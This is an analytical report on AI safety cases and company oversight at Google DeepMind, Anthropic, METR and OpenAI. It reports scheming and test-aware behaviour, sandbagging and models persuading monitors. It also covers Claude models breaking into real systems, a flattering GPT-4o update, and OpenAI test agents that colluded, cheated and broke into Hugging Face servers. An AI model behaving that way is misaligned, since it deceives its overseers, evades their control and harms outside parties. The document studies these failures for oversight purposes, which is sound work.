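The estimates apply to the bare template, before a developer has tried to answer any of the defeaters. Seven of the estimates lie within eleven percentage points of each other, which suggests that the panel could barely distinguish between them. Repeated runs gave similar results, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

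### How doubts add up

Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of four sub-claims: its list covers the important threats, the tasks represent them, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and this ability will not rise much after release. The argument works only if all four are true. If their failures are independent, the probability of that is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The worst case is that no two sub-claims ever fail together, so each one takes away a separate 5%:

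1 − (4 × 0.05) = 0.80

In the best case, the four steps only ever fail together, and confidence stays at 95%. This overlap helps a safety case because every step has to hold. It hurts a company with two escalation routes, where a warning gets through if either route works.

Barrett and colleagues take both calculations, the product method and the sum of doubts, from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. They applied them to one small part of the cyber case, the promise to deal with a novel attack within seven days. The developer would have one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. For illustration, they assigned confidence of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for these three steps, and added figures for four side-claims. The product method gave 20% confidence in the promise, and the sum of doubts gave 0%. To reach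 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, and the complete safety case has many more than seven.

The model may be harmless even if a step in the argument is wrong, so a confidence of 81% does not mean a 19% chance of disaster. Splitting one assumption into three explicit ones can also lower the score, even though it makes the argument clearer. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to establish but thought that trying to produce them improved the safety case. Assurance 2.0 recommends such numbers mainly for less critical systems, but decision-makers most need to know how confident to be when the possible harm is greatest.

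A developer can honestly reach a higher figure in two ways. It can make a weaker claim, for example that losses above a stated amount have at most a stated probability. It can also find separate lines of evidence for the same claim, so that the claim still has support if one fails.

### Google DeepMind's case on stealth and situational awareness

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that applies an inability argument to a different danger. The danger is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to the safety case, a model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it has both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both, so the safety case concludes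 that it cannot cause severe harm this way.

The company therefore only has to show that one of the two abilities is missing. If it were 80% confident that each ability was missing, and the two judgements were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so it could be 96% confident that at least one was missing. However, a model that underperformed on purpose would distort both sets of tests, so the judgements are not independent.

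In one awareness test, the model must notice that its settings limit how much it can write, and change them to complete a longer piece. In one stealth test, it works as a customer-support agent that can resolve more requests by breaking rules if it avoids occasional checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, and Google judged that it had not reached the relevant capability level. Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts thought this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough, so the company's reassurance depended on the awareness and stealth tests. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that the next version improved on misalignment tests, without giving details, and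 said it was too inconsistent to reach the capability level.

Six people spent about four person-months on an unusually thorough outside review of the original safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model realises it has to change a configuration file. Only two of the five stealth tests gave the argument meaningful support. In one of the other three, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

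The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires such stealth. Google DeepMind had argued that it does, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe damage. The reviewers cited CrowdStrike's faulty software update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers themselves set as the threshold for severe losses. Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well a company would catch deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike update shows that one change can get through ordinary controls and do enormous damage without anyone hiding anything.

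Sandbagging is the most serious objection. A model with even modest awareness of its situation would have the means and a motive to deliberately fail tests of that awareness. Google DeepMind listed this objection but did not resolve it. The reviewers, however, judged the document by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used it for one or meant it only as research. They also praised it for being more explicit than most published safety arguments, which partly explains why they could find so many faults.

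Google DeepMind's current framework does not require the company to write such a document for a model like Gemini 3 Pro. If a model reaches none of the capability levels, the framework treats its risk as acceptable. It requires a safety case only after a model reaches a critical level, by which point the inability argument has already failed. The model report that the European Code requires partly fills this gap.

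### When the model can do it

Inability arguments stop holding as models improve. In one generation, models went from solving half of Google's hard cyber challenges to solving almost all of them. Suppose a later model is tested with its safeguards off and, without human help, breaks into a realistic simulated company network that nobody is defending.

An inability argument is supposed to hold without safeguards, so their absence would not weaken this result as evidence against one. The absence of defenders would matter more, because the developer might still argue that its model cannot defeat an alert security team. But the developer could hardly maintain the template's claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. Harder tests, like those Google introduced, can show that a model still has limits, but they cannot restore a claim that the model's performance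 has already disproved. Developers can still use inability arguments for weaker models and for other kinds of harm.

Goemans and colleagues name two alternatives. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that safeguards prevent it, as in the earlier example of a model that runs code under a monitor. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model will behave well even though it could do otherwise. Google DeepMind's framework also allows for this second argument, because the company can accept a model that has crossed the stealth and awareness threshold if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies.

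Each alternative needs different evidence. A control argument requires people to test the safeguards by trying to defeat them. The developer also has to protect the weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. The evidence for trustworthiness is mixed so far. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated auditor tried harder to provoke it. These rates do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. They may also be too low, because the models usually behaved more safely when they recognised a test.

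A control argument also depends much more than an inability argument on how the company runs from day to day. A model that cannot carry out an attack still cannot do so when a monitor breaks down. If the argument relies on the monitor, somebody has to notice the breakdown and have the authority to stop the model. As inability arguments fail, developers will therefore rely more on their escalation routes.

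### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the methods behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end of development, to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and which tests confirm but do not replace. A developer that argues its model cannot do the harm is mostly reporting that it looked for a dangerous ability and did not find one.

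They also find a fault in the cyber template's notation. The claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence supports it. The gap is real but repairable, and Barrett and colleagues had already filled in some of the missing steps when they broke down the seven-day promise.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who is dealing with it. The developer would first try to remove each hazard, for example by changing the training data, and then reduce whatever it could not remove. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that a company may stop only when further measures would cost grossly more than they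 are worth. The paper's worked example, written in Goal Structuring Notation, covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

The criticism of timing is convincing. A developer that begins its safety case just before release can no longer cheaply change how it trained the model, and has strong reasons to find the result acceptable. The comparison with engines is weaker, because AI developers understand much less about how their design choices produce particular abilities. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Whether safety cases reduced accidents in older industries is a separate question. A hazard log would not prove that a model which failed a test lacks the ability, but a developer that had kept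 a hazard log would already have a record of its other controls, and of who had accepted the remaining risk, when its model passed the test.

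## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, formally accept the remaining risk from the company's models. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report in which it makes its case about how large the catastrophic risk from its models is and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy as a result. The policy doesn't say what happens if they disagree.

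The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, decides what unclear passages mean, and is one of the people staff can report breaches to. The post is only partly a second-line role because the officer also approves decisions.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Both must give their own approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks. This is a sensible place for an extra check. Google DeepMind's framework allows similar reasoning but does not name anyone who must approve it.

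In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the trust the power to ask for an external review of any risk report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Management therefore can't pick a friendly reviewer on its own. However, the policy gives the trust no power to stop a release, except in the case of rivals' risks.

As another check, Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete report. They now receive a lightly redacted version, a change Anthropic attributes to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

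### From pause thresholds to risk reports

Earlier versions of the policy set capability thresholds in advance and specified safeguards for each. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The policy still has thresholds, but it now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

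Anthropic's own plans can differ widely from what it recommends for developers in general. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

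Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also found lists of specific safeguards too rigid, because nobody can say years ahead which tests and protections a new model will need.

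Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but these depend on its competitors. It will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can argue that the risk is contained. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, until it matches them. Neither condition is likely to hold. Anthropic would need to know a lot about its competitors' unpublished work, and the second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures. Version 3.1 clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances, but doesn't require it to.

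Nathan Calvin also criticized this change. In the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says, accurately, that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is plausible, but every developer can make it, including those with worse safeguards. Fixed thresholds also let an outsider at least ask whether a model had crossed the line and whether the safeguards were in place. Now the company writes an argument and two of its own people judge it, so much more depends on whoever checks that argument.

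Fixed thresholds had not worked all that well, though. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. The company had also failed to follow some of its own rules to the letter. In October 2024 it disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year:

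| Lapse | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous passage |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability | Began to track such gaps systematically |
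| Tests in one area were not designed to show the required sixfold safety buffer | Replaced the buffer with a looser requirement |

Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters. The weak testing is more serious, because an inability argument depends on tests that draw out everything a model can do. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. Some of those changes were reasonable, but they show how easily a company can change a voluntary policy to match its practice.

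### The misalignment argument of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and describes the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. The report therefore covers internal deployment as well as released models.

The longest argument in the report concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic considers eight routes by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it could deliberately do poor safety research, tamper with the training of its successors, or keep running inside the company without anyone noticing. Anthropic then makes eight claims, which are separate from the routes.

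Claims 2 to 6 concern accidental misalignment that does harm through one of the eight routes. Anthropic distinguishes known problems from severe ones it has not found. It divides the unknown ones into pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that the problem exists, times the harm it would do, times the chance that nobody stops it.

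| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has observed it | Little (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | No separate estimate | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

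Claim 2 rests on Anthropic's observations so far. Its models sometimes misbehave to finish a task, but the company has found no sign that they secretly pursue other goals. When it published the report, however, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment. Models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned showed detectable signs of it. The new models' training was unlikely to have produced such misalignment, and Anthropic's alignment tests would probably have found it. The same arguments support Claim 4 less strongly, because behaviour that appears only in rare situations is harder to find. Anthropic therefore adds that a model would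 have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so.

Claim 5 relies on monitoring. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, that some attempts would take place where the company monitors its models, and that it would notice at least one and respond. If a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts, provided that they are independent. They may not be, because a method that evades a monitor once will probably evade it again. Catching a later attempt also helps little if an earlier one has already done irreversible damage, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop irreversible harm too.

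The last two claims cover what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of the important routes to harm, mainly on the grounds that the company has looked carefully. Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low, because it would be hard to do unnoticed and few people would want to.

The conclusion depends most on Claim 1, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic uses to assess and control them. Several other claims are based partly on the lack of evidence of misalignment, which is evidence that there is none only if the models can't hide misalignment.

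Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden problem, and that such a problem would show itself 90% of the time. If Anthropic looks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If the model is better at hiding, so that the problem shows itself only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves a chance of about 7%:

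(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.072

Claim 3 is the argument's other main support. Anthropic is only somewhat confident that it could stop a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment, so it relies mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely. This belief also depends on the models being unable to hide, so a mistake in Claim 1 would weaken most of the argument. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review may catch errors in reasoning, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude hides anything.

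Anthropic raised its rating of this risk one step, from "very low" to "low". It thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating, so the change probably reflects lower confidence more than proof of a new danger. According to the report, the argument could fail if models are better at hiding or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as they grow. Recent incidents had also given the company less reason for confidence. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

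### What METR found

METR, the non-profit that surveyed the published frameworks, has reviewed these arguments since Anthropic's first attempt. In October 2025, before risk reports were part of the policy, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their general claims about Claude Opus 4 were that it was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

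METR had good access for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to the review, Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critical review by one of its own teams and samples of test data. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR expected the report's argument to depend on. METR interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It then graded each claim on the quality of the evidence and the reasoning.

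METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad goals almost instinctively, without spelling them out in the written reasoning that Anthropic examined. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and did not think it created a significant risk. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the issues that were dropped.

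The August 2026 report makes eight main claims, and the earlier argument that the models are unreliable on long tasks is not among them. The claim about hiding, which was second of three in the pilot, is now first.

In March, METR (2026) published its next review, of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It reviewed the original report of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March, which it expected Anthropic to publish in similar form. METR again accepted that the risk was low. But it was concerned that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected, and that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests,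 which would make good results less informative.

The May 2026 review was much more critical. It examined the claim in Anthropic's February risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. That claim rested partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the framing poor and the answer options too coarse for the survey to show much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research well before it replaced researchers.

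METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument had not established it. The review also came late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

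In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

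METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but for different reasons. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026) reports that METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. METR did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a high risk if there were one. Its reasoning was close to an inability argument, which will eventually fail as models improve.

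METR also challenged Claim 1. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether a model could evade internal monitoring. METR found the benchmark a poor proxy for this ability, partly because it missed cases in which a model persuades the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, as models later did in real incidents. At least one incident also fitted the description of severe context-dependent misalignment, which Claim 4 treats as unlikely to cause much harm. METR concluded that this cast doubt on the wider argument that such incidents were improbable.

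The internal version made METR more worried than the public one would have. Its examples of past misbehaviour, and of how the monitoring responded, led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also raised its estimate of the risk from two routes that involve sabotage of safety research. It recommended publishing four of the redacted items, testing the whole monitoring system by trying to defeat it, and adding a missing route to harm, in which AI corrupts the company's internal decisions about safety. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, but the redacted material lowered its confidence in the safeguards, and readers would need to know how far to trust those safeguards once the models become more capable.

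In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR had received the private report and extensive internal data as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

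Much of the disagreement seems to be about how to report a speed-up close to a factor of two. Anthropic's public report described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more uncertain private version. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it made the result seem more certain than it was.

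Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July, one week before the date the report covers. The threshold requires AI progress as a whole to run at twice the earlier rate. The revision clarified that steady or slowing progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company argues that steady progress gives less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. This distinction is reasonable, and nothing shows that Anthropic timed the revision to avoid a result. But when a company can redefine a threshold as it gets close to it, there is more need for someone outside the company to judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

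### Did the reviews change any decisions?

METR's reviews changed Anthropic's documents. The pilot report improved during the review, and METR expected revised versions of the February sabotage report and the February risk report. But there is no public sign that a review led Anthropic to delay a release, withdraw a model or reject a plan it had already approved.

The order of events makes such an effect unlikely. A report goes to the board once the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and the policy allows Anthropic to send it to outside reviewers up to a week after the board receives it. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The models are usually in use by then, so a critical review can influence only the next decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report and says it may require this later.

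External review is also optional in most cases. Anthropic must arrange one if the trust asks for it, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the risk. METR's opinion that Anthropic has plausibly crossed a threshold does not trigger anything by itself.

The best evidence of a practical effect comes from the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An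 initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as severe.

Preparing for an outside reviewer thus exposed an incident that the company's own search had missed, and led to a search more than 3,000 times as large. The larger search was a changed decision, though not one about whether to release a model, and it is better evidence than a revised report because it concerned what the models had actually done. By contrast, Anthropic announced changes to its security and alignment practices in August in response to the incidents themselves, while METR's independent review of the incidents was still being planned.

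Outside review may also have unseen effects. Staff may test more carefully when they know that METR will read the results, or drop a weak argument before writing it down. But Anthropic could also treat METR's repeated agreement that risk is low as permission to continue, and pay less attention to METR's criticism of how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Public evidence is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

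One problem Anthropic disclosed in the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, was an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. This is much like the engineer's discovery in the earlier example. A reviewer who reads a finished report learns of such a gap only if the company has found it and written it down.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

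On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and internal tools at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. They can observe how Anthropic trains its models and whether safeguards work in practice. Anthropic cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks as a precedent.

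According to Akinai's report, Anthropic does not give METR customer data, legally privileged material or details of its models' internal architecture. Anthropic argues that architecture is rarely relevant to risk and that a leak would be damaging, since METR also works with competitors. It can approve exceptions. The six are not allowed to share what they learn with the rest of METR.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers according to their access and their right to publish:

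| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only what Anthropic selects for a narrow study | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | Broader | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions of certain kinds, and the evaluator can say whether they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 |

METR's new terms remove the veto that Anthropic held over the October review, but Anthropic has the final say on whether a passage falls into a category that it may redact. METR can tell the public how much access it had.

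*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already answered no in September, after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

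Anthropic's October announcement comes closest to a reply. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The scaling policy goes further by barring reviewers who are related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic, and it applies the same rule to their superiors. As written, these rules cover Gyges's example of the accountant, but not friendships or a shared workplace, the ties METR disclosed. METR's willingness to call evidence inadequate counts in favour of its independence, but it has not yet concluded that Anthropic's risk is unacceptable, which would be a harder test.

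Financial dependence on Anthropic is less of a problem with METR than with some other evaluators. Anthropic is discussing a trial in which non-profits such as METR would pay for part of the embedded work themselves. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for similar work, although it says that such funding should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, neither of which exists yet as a source.

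The complaint about staffing is harder to judge. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case also took six people, so a team of that size could examine a good deal at Anthropic. But Anthropic has hundreds of millions of transcripts, so the team would have to choose where to look. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related caution from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

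Gyges's best-supported point is that METR has no authority to stop Anthropic. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary. The company has signed a White House accord that commits it to working with independent evaluators, but the accord does not give METR the power of a bank regulator. METR can only publish its findings and hope that customers, investors or legislators respond.

Redactions weakened METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November, three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic still had the right to redact any non-public information in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. METR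 remained free to state its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders could not check whether METR had chosen the right one.

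## OpenAI's approval process and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI holds its main internal review before a release, whereas METR usually reads Anthropic's arguments when the models are already in use. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's procedure, and its second version, dated 15 April 2025, applied to all the decisions described here. It covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" creates a new, unprecedented route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

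### From test results to a decision

Staff run automated tests on a model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from different parts of the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The Capabilities Report can support an inability argument. If that argument fails, the Safeguards Report has to support a control argument or a trustworthiness argument.

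The group then recommends the release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and formally accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

The advisory group has little formal independence. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without consulting it. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so this second line can object to a decision but cannot delay it. The staff who do the assessments have also moved. Responding to the report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, OpenAI told The Next Web that the research leaders for all three areas report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI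 split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Google's, however. It must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

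### What starts the process

The process starts when OpenAI plans a deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and that no existing Safeguards Report covers. This includes every frontier model meant for outside customers, as well as agents (models that act through software tools) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. OpenAI can also select a version of a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release. The advisory group decides unclear cases.

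Much of the work inside the company therefore falls outside the process unless someone chooses to bring it in. A research model that a few employees use and that OpenAI never intends to release does not clearly count as a deployment, and neither does a test of that model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, pointed out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Even in that category, the framework requires internal safeguards only for "large-scale internal deployment".

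The critique also noted that OpenAI had not worked out how to handle Critical models. The framework required the company to halt development of such models until it had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

### A release that testers doubted

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing the framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

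OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) why it had released the update. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out models by hand had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, so they had no measurements to support their impression. The company released the update anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

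In this case the warning did reach people who could stop the release. They in effect asked the doubters to prove there was a problem, but the company had never built a test that could do so. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because flattery falls far below its threshold for severe harm. The framework also covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and OpenAI had just dropped persuasion from the risks tracked in the new version.

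OpenAI said it would now explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was an impression and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery and to let some users volunteer for early access to updates. These changes are sensible, but they all concern launches, and OpenAI's next serious failure happened during an internal test.

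### Six weeks of warnings

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running without its usual protections, and a research model that only a few employees used. The test, ExploitGym, was supposed to isolate every agent from the others and from the internet. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat.

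Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes what its staff had seen in the weeks before.

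| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they decided | What would have carried the warning further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Unknown, as is the team's authority to stop anything | A rule that such sightings go to the security leaders |
| 27 June | On-call responders | That the evaluation did not need to stop | A rule to stop first, and a record of the May sighting |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | To take a compromised service offline and repair it; tests resumed on 7 July | Knowledge that the agents were communicating |
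| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as is known | Nothing | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning, with someone on call |
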